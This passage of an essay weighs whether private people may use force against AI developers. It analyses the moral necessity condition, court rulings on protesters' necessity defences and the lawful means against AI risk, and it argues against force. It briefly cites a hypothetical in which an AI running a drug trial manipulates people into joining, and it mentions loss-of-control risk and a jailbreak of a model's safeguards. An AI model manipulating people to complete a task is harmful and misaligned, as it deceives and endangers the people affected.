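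But the man on the tracks has only seconds, and his lever will certainly save him. A private person worried about AI has no means that is certain to work, but he has time to try to change legislators' minds. Eggert argues that a defender who can get someone else to avert the threat with much less harm may be required to do so, unless this would burden him unreasonably. In her example, country A could counter a rogue state only by a military intervention that would kill many innocent people, while country B could do so by diplomatic pressure. If A can get B to act, A's intervention may be unnecessary even though it is the only effective thing A can do alone. The private person is in a similar position, because he can't regulate a company himself but can put pressure on people who can.

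This answers the puzzle even for someone who prefers the agent-centred conception. Eggert observes that we could express her view in agent-centred terms by including other people's options among those a defender compares. A private person can also try to persuade a legislature himself, just as the woman in Bowen's case can call the police.

A private person considering force has to compare how likely people are to be protected if he uses it with how likely they are to be protected if he doesn't. The second figure includes everything that other campaigners, officials and judges will do without him, so it can be substantial even though his own letter or donation will rarely decide whether a law passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their lawful efforts have a 20 per cent chance of averting the catastrophe, and that private force would have a 1 per cent chance if those efforts failed.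 Force would then appear to raise the overall chance to 20.8 per cent. But if it also discredited the campaigners and reduced their chance to 19 per cent, the overall chance would be about 19.8 per cent, lower than if he had done nothing.

### Locke on the time to appeal

The trolley victim may act because he has no time to get help. Time is also central to the philosopher John Locke's account of when people living under a government may use force. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), he says that if a thief has already stolen everything a man owns, the man may not harm the thief and must go to law. But he may kill a thief who attacks him to take only his horse or coat. Locke reasons that the attacker may go on to kill him and "allows not time to appeal to our common judge", and that the law could not give him back his life.

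Locke applies a similar rule to resisting rulers. According to Mack (2022), in *The Essential John Locke*, section 207 of the treatise permits force only as a last resort against a ruler who will violate someone's rights, when the existing legal system offers no reliable remedy for the loss. On this reading, a legal remedy that is unavailable in practice would not rule out force.

Part of Locke's reasoning fits AI risk very well, because no court could put extinction right afterwards. But the danger that critics of AI describe has developed over years, which has given people time to sue, petition and campaign. Locke says that an appeal to the law serves "to prevent future harm" as well as to deal with damage already done.

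A defender of force could point out that Locke requires time for the law's decision as well as for the appeal. If a lawsuit will take five years and the catastrophe will come in three, the court's decision will come too late to prevent it. That would be a good reason to discount the lawsuit, but it wouldn't show that there is no time for other lawful means. Courts can issue temporary orders before a full trial, and legislatures and regulators sometimes act quickly. The strength of this reply depends on how much time is left, which people who study AI dispute.

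Locke also thinks that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power begins a state of war with him. Critics might say that a company does this to everyone if it builds a machine nobody can control. The comparison is strained, since Locke is describing people who use force or have declared that they intend to, and AI developers have declared no design on anyone's life. Even a sound comparison wouldn't settle the matter, because Locke holds that the right of war against an aggressor in the same society comes from the lack of anyone to appeal to.

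### Three ways a lawful means can be missing

Someone who says that the lawful means have run out might be making any of three very different complaints: that none existed, that officials refused to use them, or that people used them and lost.

No court has general authority over every AI company in the world, so a person may have nowhere to sue a developer in another country. Locke says that people with no common judge are in a state of nature, and in a passage reprinted in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 16-19* he says the same of independent states. But he distinguishes this from a state of war, which begins only with force or a declared intention to use it. The person's own government can also negotiate with the developer's. If no statute forbids a dangerous project, a lawsuit may be hopeless, but a legislature can still forbid the project. The claim that lawful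 means are missing is much stronger from people who have no vote, no independent courts and no freedom to speak, because they may have nobody to appeal to.

Officials may also refuse to use powers they have. Locke allows force where judges exist but deny a remedy by "a manifest perverting of justice", twisting the law to protect violent people. An official who declines to act against AI companies may doubt the evidence, prefer a different policy or lack the votes. None of these is a perversion of justice, though a critic of the companies might call it one. Locke also requires the perversion to be "manifest", and Mack stresses that, for Locke, people who merely imagine that a ruler's actions are unlawful act unjustly themselves if they resist by force. So a private person would need good evidence that officials are corrupt and not just unconvinced. Even then, he would have to consider whether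 voters, other courts or another branch of government could overrule them.

Locke is sometimes less willing to allow force. In the chapter on conquest that Teaching American History reprints, he considers a man who has been robbed in his house and can't get justice, or is too badly injured or too poor to seek it. Locke says "there is nothing left but patience", though the man's son or grandson may renew the appeal. Perhaps he thinks the courts remain available for a later attempt after a single injustice, but not after a systematic perversion of the law. Either way, this advice doesn't fully apply to AI, because extinction would leave no descendants to go back to court. The people alive now would have to renew the appeal themselves, before any catastrophe.

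Losing a lawsuit or a vote is the weakest reason to say that lawful means are missing, since the person who lost had that means available and used it. The defeat may close one route, as a final judgment usually ends a particular claim, but it seldom closes the rest. Campaigners can bring back a defeated bill after an election or take the same proposal to another legislature. The defeat gives them reason to think success is less likely, and they may take that into account when comparing options.

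A long run of defeats could show that the remaining lawful means are practically useless, and then those means wouldn't make force unnecessary. So on this view, the prospect of another election doesn't by itself rule out the necessity of force. But the defeats alone wouldn't show that force would do any better.

If losing were enough to make lawful means unavailable, courts and legislatures could settle almost nothing, because almost every dispute has a loser. An AI company that lost a case could use the same argument to defy its regulator. Locke thought that where nobody has authority to decide, the smallest disagreement may end in war, and that avoiding this is one great reason for having a government. Many people would add that only the state may use force to settle such disputes, which would be a separate reason why a private person who loses may not use it.

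A defeat in court or in the legislature can also be evidence about the threat. Judges or legislators who heard the case for restricting AI and rejected it may have noticed a real weakness in it, or they may have been ignorant or under pressure from the industry. Because necessity is evidence-relative, a reasonable person has to ask which explanation is more likely and can't assume that anyone who disagreed with him was corrupt.

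A person who loses in court still has the right to defend herself. Suppose a judge refuses to grant a woman a protective order against a man, and he later attacks her. She may fight back, because nobody else can help her at that moment. But the refusal doesn't permit her to attack him in his home the week before, when she can still appeal, stay somewhere safe or call the police.

### People who cause their own lack of options

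Lawful means might also be unavailable because the defender neglected them. In the standard example, from Schwartz, a man destroys his taser and so has no milder option when he shoots a murderer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this case Damage.

Schwartz (2020), in *Necessity Historically Considered*, argues that we should judge such a person by the options he had earlier. Once a defender has a solid presumption that an attack is coming, which may be long before it happens, he has to choose the least harmful way of stopping it. If he fails to acquire or keep the means to do so, he may be "irrevocably in breach of necessity". So a man who expects an attack and deliberately leaves his taser at home seems to be in much the same position as one who destroys it. This verdict is less plausible if keeping the milder option would have been a heavy burden on him.

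Schwartz thinks the shooting may still be a lesser evil because excessive harm inflicted in defence is generally less bad than wanton harm. Excessive harm is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, while wanton harm achieves nothing valuable. Shooting the murderer is excessive, while the murder would be wanton.

Jonas Haeg rejects this distinction in *Necessity Over Time* (2025). According to the encyclopedia, he argues that third parties have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. He also thinks that the man who destroyed his taser would be permitted to kill several murderers, even though several deaths are not a lesser evil than one. This seems to be a serious problem for Schwartz's explanation.

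Haeg instead proposes an ahistorical standard of necessity for defence against culpable people and a historical standard for defence against people who pose a threat without being culpable. The historical standard takes into account how the defender's past decisions affected the options he has now, and the ahistorical standard doesn't. Violating the historical standard makes defence harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

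Suppose a man has believed for years that AI may kill everyone, but has never written to a legislator, joined a campaign or supported a lawsuit. He now claims that force is his only option. While the lawful means remain open, both of Haeg's standards count against him. Refusing to use those means doesn't make them unavailable, just as a working taser in someone's pocket is still available if he refuses to reach for it.

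His years of inaction would matter more if the lawful means had since closed. Schwartz's view suggests that he would then violate the necessity condition by using force, because he saw the danger coming and didn't try milder means. On Haeg's view, the answer would depend on whether the developers were culpable. They might not be if they reasonably believed that their work made AI safer, and his inaction would then make force against them harder to justify.

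The comparison with the taser is imperfect because the taser would have stopped the murderer, while one more campaigner probably wouldn't have changed the law. The man's neglect may therefore have made little difference. He would also be acting on behalf of other people, and it seems unfair for them to be less protected because he was lazy. His inaction would then be a fairly weak objection to his using force.

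A private person who claims that lawful means of reducing AI risk are no longer open needs evidence for it. He doesn't have to try every one of them himself, since other people's failures could give him that evidence. But if he has neither tried them nor looked carefully at what happened to those who did, he has little basis for saying that they can't protect people well enough.

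## How do courts treat the claim that no lawful alternative was left?

Protesters who break the law to prevent a disaster sometimes plead the necessity defence, and a judge must decide whether they had a lawful alternative. American judges usually conclude that they had one, often before a jury has heard the argument. These rulings are useful here because many of the defendants had spent years trying lawful means. But courts also refuse the plea for reasons that have little to do with whether the defendant acted wrongly.

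### What a defendant has to show

The necessity defence was traditionally for people whom natural forces had left with only bad choices, such as a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) reproduces an appeal ruling that sets out the modern Californian version. The defendant must have broken the law to prevent a significant evil, had no adequate alternative, and created no greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also have believed in good faith that her act was necessary, the belief must have been reasonable, and she must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. The judge may refuse to put the defence to the jury if she lacks substantial evidence for any of these six elements.

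Several of these elements resemble parts of the moral condition. The reasonable-belief requirement makes the defence largely evidence-relative, and the last element would count against the man in Schwartz's example who destroyed his own taser. Federal courts in the western states use a shorter list. The defendant must have chosen the lesser evil, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected her act to avert that harm, and had no legal alternative.

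The Supreme Court said in United States v. Bailey (1980) that the defences of duress and necessity both fail if the defendant had "a reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law". The defendants had escaped from a jail in Washington, D.C., and stayed away for between one and three and a half months. They said they had fled fires, beatings and threats. They lost because they had no evidence of a genuine effort to return once the danger had passed. The Court didn't decide whether they had a lawful alternative to escaping in the first place. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that the jury should have heard about the conditions in the jail.

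Under Bailey, a person who is justified in breaking the law has to stop when the reason for breaking it ends. The word "reasonable" suggests that a lawful alternative with no realistic prospect of working wouldn't count.

California courts often treat calling the police as a lawful alternative. In LexPlug's *People v. Miceli*, a summary of a case from the early 2000s, a man believed that a neighbour was endangering his partner's life by supplying her with drugs. He wasn't entitled to a necessity instruction, because he had no substantial evidence that lawful options such as calling the police were inadequate. Justia's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* describes a contrasting case, in which a homeless man broke an ordinance against sleeping in park areas. The appeal court held that the jury should have considered necessity, because he had no money to sleep anywhere else. Campaigning to repeal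 the ordinance was a lawful option, but it would not have given him a place to sleep that night.

### Schoon and the possibility of action by Congress

On 4 December 1989, about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American spending in El Salvador. They chanted, threw fake blood around the lobby and refused a federal officer's order to leave. Gregory Schoon and two others argued that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed in El Salvador. The trial judge accepted that their motives were humanitarian but rejected the necessity defence as a matter of law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, upheld the convictions in United States v. Schoon (1991).

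The appeal court distinguished direct from indirect civil disobedience. Direct civil disobedience means breaking the law one objects to, or preventing its enforcement in a particular case where it would cause a specific harm. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters, for example, were defying the rule they opposed. Indirect civil disobedience means breaking some other law to draw attention to a cause. Schoon's protest was indirect because he did not object to the rules about obstructing tax offices.

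The court held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, and gave three reasons. The existence of a constitutional law or policy isn't a harm that courts can recognise. The protest was also unlikely to prevent the killings, because Congress would still have to change its mind. Finally, Congress could always change the policy, so lawful efforts to persuade it were always an alternative, however unlikely to succeed. Judge Fernandez agreed with the result but doubted the majority's assumption that the defence rests only on comparing good and bad consequences.

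A blockade of an AI company looks mostly indirect under this definition, because the people blocking the door aren't protesting trespass law. They might reply that they are stopping a specific danger at its source, like someone who keeps a demolition crew out of an occupied house. This reply would be more convincing if the blockade stopped any dangerous work.

### The climate cases

Schoon does not bind state courts applying state law, and some have been more willing to let climate activists argue necessity. On 11 October 2016, activists shut down oil pipelines in four states. Their trials had quite different results, although the activists had done much the same thing for the same reason.

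Kenneth Ward closed a pipeline valve in Washington State, and the judge at trial refused to let him argue necessity to the jury. The first jury couldn't agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. In State v. Ward (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals overturned the conviction, holding that the judge had violated Ward's constitutional right to present a defence. Under Washington law, a defendant can show that he had no reasonable legal alternative by showing that he tried the alternatives, that he had no time to try them, or that past failures had shown them to be useless. Ward had offered evidence of some forty years of environmental work that had mostly failed to achieve what was needed. The court held that a jury should have been allowed to weigh this evidence, but didn't decide whether it proved necessity.

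Annette Klapstein and others faced charges over pipelines in Minnesota. The trial judge allowed the necessity defence, and prosecutors appealed before trial. In State v. Klapstein (2018), the Minnesota Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal by two votes to one because prosecutors had not shown that the ruling would seriously damage their case. The trial judge then restricted the expert evidence, and after the prosecution presented its case, he acquitted the defendants because prosecutors had not proved that they damaged a pipeline. The jury never considered necessity, so the acquittal doesn't show that the defence would have succeeded.

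Judges in North Dakota and Montana refused the defence to other participants in the same day's action, and juries convicted them. In Boston in March 2018, however, a judge found thirteen people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline not responsible on grounds of necessity. Prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so there was no jury and much less was at stake.

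British judges have been stricter. In July 2024, a London jury convicted Roger Hallam and four other members of the climate group Just Stop Oil of conspiracy to cause a public nuisance, for organising protests that blocked the M25 motorway in November 2022. The judge had ruled that the dangers of climate change gave them no defence. He sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and the others to four, but the Court of Appeal shortened all five sentences in 2025.

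These courts disagree mainly about who should judge the alternatives. In Schoon the judges decided the question for every case at once, while in Ward they left it to a jury that had heard what the defendant had tried. Ward is closer to the moral necessity condition, which requires evidence about how well each alternative would protect people. But a defendant with Ward's history of lawful efforts could still lose, since a jury might decide that those efforts had made progress, though slowly, over forty years, or that closing one valve for a few hours would protect nobody.

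### Killings of abortion doctors

Two men who killed doctors for performing abortions also claimed to be protecting others. Paul Hill killed a doctor and a volunteer escort in Florida in July 1994. The trial judge refused to let Hill argue that the killings were justified, and the jury convicted him of first-degree murder. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the ruling and the death sentence in 1996, reasoning that lawful abortion was not a harm covered by the necessity defence. Florida executed Hill in 2003.

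Scott Roeder killed a doctor in Kansas in May 2009. The judge rejected the necessity defence but let Roeder tell the jury about his beliefs, since they might support a verdict of voluntary manslaughter. In Kansas, that verdict can cover someone who honestly but unreasonably believes that deadly force is justified. After hearing the testimony, the judge refused to offer the jury that option, because the doctor's work was lawful and no attack was imminent. The jury convicted Roeder of murder. When the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2014, it drew on City of Wichita v. Tilson (1993), a case about trespass at a clinic. In Tilson, the court had held that the law must recognise the harm a defendant wants to prevent, and that letting personal beliefs justify interference with other people's legal rights would lead to anarchy.

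Justia explains that California similarly bars defendants from pleading necessity for interfering with someone else's exercise of a constitutional right, a rule that courts there applied to demonstrators at an abortion clinic. The principle extends beyond constitutional rights because California judges look to public policy when deciding what counts as an evil. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's text of Hsiung cites a case in which a person hoarded dozens of cats to save them from being put down. The defence failed because state law expressly allows cats to be put down. If a legislature regulated AI development without banning it, a prosecutor could argue that the legislature had likewise chosen to allow it.

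The legality of an activity is a good reason for a court to reject the plea, because judges have to apply the law, but it is a poor answer to the moral question, since a legal activity can still threaten people's lives. A person who believes that AI may kill everyone won't change her mind when she learns that building it is lawful. We can't learn much from the rulings against Hill and Roeder about whether lawful means would have protected anyone, because the courts had no need to examine those means closely.

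### The animal-rights ruling in California

The Hsiung decision does examine the lawful alternatives, and it matters for AI protesters because it comes from the appeal court whose district includes San Francisco. Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal-rights group Direct Action Everywhere, took part in protests at two poultry farms in 2018 and 2019, where activists entered without permission and removed birds they believed were suffering. He and other activists had earlier reported their concerns to the district attorney and the sheriff, who took no action. A jury convicted him of two counts of trespass and one of conspiracy.

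The appeal court held that Hsiung could not use the necessity defence. According to Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the judges thought that long preparation undermined the claim of an emergency, since the activists had taken legal advice, hired a vet and trained people for the protests. They also noted that California law gives private people a way to complain about animal cruelty and obtain official action, and there was no evidence that Hsiung had used it.

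The point about planning is weaker as a moral argument than as a legal one, because a person can plan carefully to prevent a harm that really is continuing every day. But the planning does show that the activists had time to try something else, which makes their failure to use the complaint procedure harder to excuse. Requiring them to use it is still fairly demanding, because Hsiung had gone to the authorities and they had done nothing. On the moral condition, we would have to ask whether this further complaint had a better chance than the ones that had failed.

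Hsiung still won part of the appeal. Conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business both require the prosecution to prove a specific intent. The court held that a sincere belief in necessity, even a mistaken one, could be evidence that Hsiung lacked that intent, and that the jury should have heard about that belief. It overturned those two convictions and upheld the one for refusing to leave. Both sides have asked the California Supreme Court to review the case, according to the Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken*.

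### The Stop AI prosecutions

Members of Stop AI planned to use the necessity defence from the start. A trial over blockades in autumn 2024 was due to begin in January 2025, and Stop AI said in its notice for the trial that its members' actions were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone". That trial seems not to have gone ahead as planned, since Gazetteer SF reported in June 2026 that Wynd Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco.

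Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired computer science teacher, was a defendant in the case over the blockade of 22 February 2025. KQED reported that the offices were closed that day, a Saturday. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Kaufmyn and two co-defendants admitted blocking the entrance. They told KQED they were going to court to raise awareness, and Kaufmyn said she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

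The defence subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evidence about the danger, but a judge cancelled the subpoena in December 2025. The defence also called Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the technology. The jury convicted Kaufmyn. Her lawyer said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed one of the four charges, interfering with a business, on First Amendment grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

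ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) reports that the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. But neither Gazetteer SF nor the San Francisco District Attorney reports whether Begert told the jury that it could acquit on grounds of necessity. Russell's testimony doesn't settle this, because evidence about AI risk could have been relevant to Kaufmyn's intent even if the judge had refused the necessity defence. The appeal court had decided Hsiung only weeks earlier, and one of the charges against her was trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The verdict is weak evidence of what jurors think about necessity, and it doesn't show how an appeal court would rule.

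The facts were difficult for Kaufmyn in any case. A blockade of a closed office could delay very little work, and the protesters could have stood on the pavement instead. After the verdict, she said Stop AI was turning its attention from the companies to City Hall, because the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to persuade the city's supervisors, one of whom she had known for years. It would be hard to argue that she had nobody left to persuade, although the supervisors may not act, and a city may not be able to stop AI development even if they do.

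### Does a legal alternative have to work?

James Cavallaro, in *The Demise of the Political Necessity Defense* (1993), criticised the blanket rule in Schoon. Critics mainly object that under Bailey the test is whether a defendant had a reasonable alternative, but Schoon counts petitioning Congress as an alternative even if there is almost no chance that Congress will listen. By that standard, lawful means can never run out while a legislature exists, though they can under the moral condition.

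The best reply draws on another part of the Schoon decision. The protesters in Tucson could not stop the killing in El Salvador themselves. Their protest could work only by helping to persuade Congress. If Congress could not be persuaded, throwing fake blood was as hopeless as writing letters, and if it could, lawful persuasion might have worked too.

The reply is not conclusive. Breaking the law may attract attention that a letter would not. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI told KQED that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world". A small, peaceful crime might therefore add something to lawful campaigning. The reply also applies less well to Ward, who stopped the oil himself for a while without needing anyone's agreement. In such cases a judge or moral philosopher has to compare the actual prospects of each option rather than rely on a general rule about legislatures.

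Courts have institutional reasons for preferring the general rule anyway. If every protester could plead necessity, twelve jurors would have to decide whether American policy on El Salvador, oil or AI was acceptable, and the next jury might decide the opposite. Voters can't remove a jury that gets such a question wrong, as they can a legislator. The Schoon court also thought protesters were using the defence to air their political grievances in court. And judges worry about the example an acquittal would set. A California court, quoting Miceli in a passage from People v. Yun (2013) reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, warned against excusing crimes aimed at "preempting some future, necessarily speculative threat to life".

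For these reasons, courts should have a strict rule, but in applying it they will sometimes convict a person who acted rightly. A conviction therefore does not prove that the defendant violated the moral condition. It would also be a mistake to treat an acquittal, or a ruling like Ward, as permission. Courts can be lenient towards peaceful trespassers partly because little harm follows if they are wrong.

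The institutional reasons are partly moral ones too. A private person deciding whether to use force has the same weaknesses that make judges wary of juries, and some that juries don't have. He may have heard only one side, nobody has selected him for impartiality, and if he kills someone, no appeal can undo it. If twelve people who have heard both sides under a judge's supervision are a poor body to decide AI policy, one frightened person acting alone is surely a worse one. He should therefore be less confident in his judgement that the lawful means are hopeless, though his evidence about the danger may still be correct.

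The more generous rulings would be of little help to a defendant who had hurt people. Ward closed a valve, and the defendants in Minnesota and Boston injured nobody. In California, a defendant who had used violence would have to show that he had not created a greater danger than the one he avoided, and that he had no adequate alternative, whether a lawsuit or a peaceful blockade. Even in Washington, where past failures can count in a defendant's favour, a person who had only read that regulation was failing would have much less evidence to show a jury than Ward did.

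## Which lawful means are open against AI risk, and what have they achieved?

Kenneth Ward could offer a court about forty years of evidence on what lawful environmental work had achieved, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) took effect only in January 2026, and the law firm Steptoe describes it as the first AI safety act to do so in the United States. Anyone who claims that lawful means have been exhausted is mostly referring to laws, lawsuits and negotiations that are at most a few years old.

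### State and European laws

A law could reduce the risk of catastrophe by forbidding dangerous work, but the American state laws so far mostly take the milder step of making companies disclose how they manage the danger.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the statute covers the risks that a model will help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. By including loss of control, the legislature addressed a risk close to the one that worries people who fear extinction.

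Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. Earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but Steptoe notes that the final law left both out.

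The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for this, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. But the exemption means that SB 53 may have effects that a private person cannot see.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the act with California's law, which it now resembles more closely. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. This power may matter more than the reporting deadline, because officials could add detail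 to the law without another vote.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Campaigners failed to get this requirement passed in California but succeeded in Illinois within a year. The audits will start too late to help against a catastrophe before 2028, although the rest of the law takes effect in January 2027.

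Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has required companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026, of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But its power covers models on the European market, and a company could train a dangerous model elsewhere and never sell it in Europe.

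The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order seeking to scale back state regulation of AI. It directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override the states (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft of such a law, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress overrode the state laws and put nothing in their place, people who want regulation could still lobby Congress, but they would lose the help of the state legislatures, which had been the most willing to listen.

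### The Commerce Department's letter

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. One clause states that the order creates no mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats the order as expanding voluntary oversight without establishing a licensing system.

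Ten days later, the government forced a company to withdraw two models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

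On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to provide it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and within hours it cut off access to both models for everyone.

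The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a particular company at once, without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but notes that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is also unclear whether a model's answer to a question from a person abroad counts as an "export".

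The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

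The dispute lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also committed the company to giving the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns, especially about foreign users.

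The letter also seems to have affected OpenAI, which never received one. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, although it had planned an open launch. The administration let the full release go ahead in July. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but they did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because companies have seen what may happen to a developer that doesn't cooperate. His *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare that autumn, noted that outsiders couldn't tell which models the still-secret framework covered or even who had access to it.

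A government took two leading models off the market worldwide in one evening without injuring anybody, and this is the important fact for the question of necessity. Anthropic objected to the government's letter but complied with it. Before June 2026, one could reasonably have doubted that any American official could do this. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute.

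Still, this was an odd success for people worried about extinction, because the government was concerned about hacking, not about losing control of AI. It restricted access to two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train better ones. It may also have acted partly out of hostility, since the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic's models. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. On 18 June, members of the House wrote to the Commerce Secretary about what the action meant for the rest of the industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*,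 2026). Officials with the discretion to withdraw a model for bad reasons could also use it to leave a dangerous one alone.

A statute could fix some of this. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill along these lines, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not yet published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

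### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can make companies pay for carelessness, and they don't require a legislative majority. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. Suits like this concern harm to individual users, and a company could lose many of them without changing its plans for more powerful models.

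The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed proposal for using lawsuits against catastrophic risk. Under ordinary negligence law, someone harmed by an AI system must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts usually apply this test narrowly. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he should have been driving such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the standard safety tests, not whether it should have built the model. Since nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe, a developer could follow all the standard practices and still impose an enormous risk.

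Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things are liable for the foreseeable harm they cause, even if they were careful.

Even that rule fails in the worst cases. Nobody can sue over human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it paid for them. Once a possible disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, making it bigger costs the company nothing more. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would have to pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system would have waited and done something far worse.

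The largest harm that punitive damages can make a company take into account depends on how common near misses are. If the company can pay at most M in any one case, and there are n near misses for every catastrophe, the limit is about n × M. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, that is 1,000 times the most the company could pay in one case. Weil concedes that the incentive is probably too weak if there are only ten.

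The numbers look much worse for extinction. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. If a company could pay at most $100 billion, courts would need about 800,000 near misses per extinction to make it bear the full cost. Liability for less than the full cost could still make developers more careful. But liability can't be the main protection against extinction, and Weil accepts that society might need a system for approving models in advance if warnings prove rare.

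Companies can also face lawsuits for being cautious. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for an exemption.

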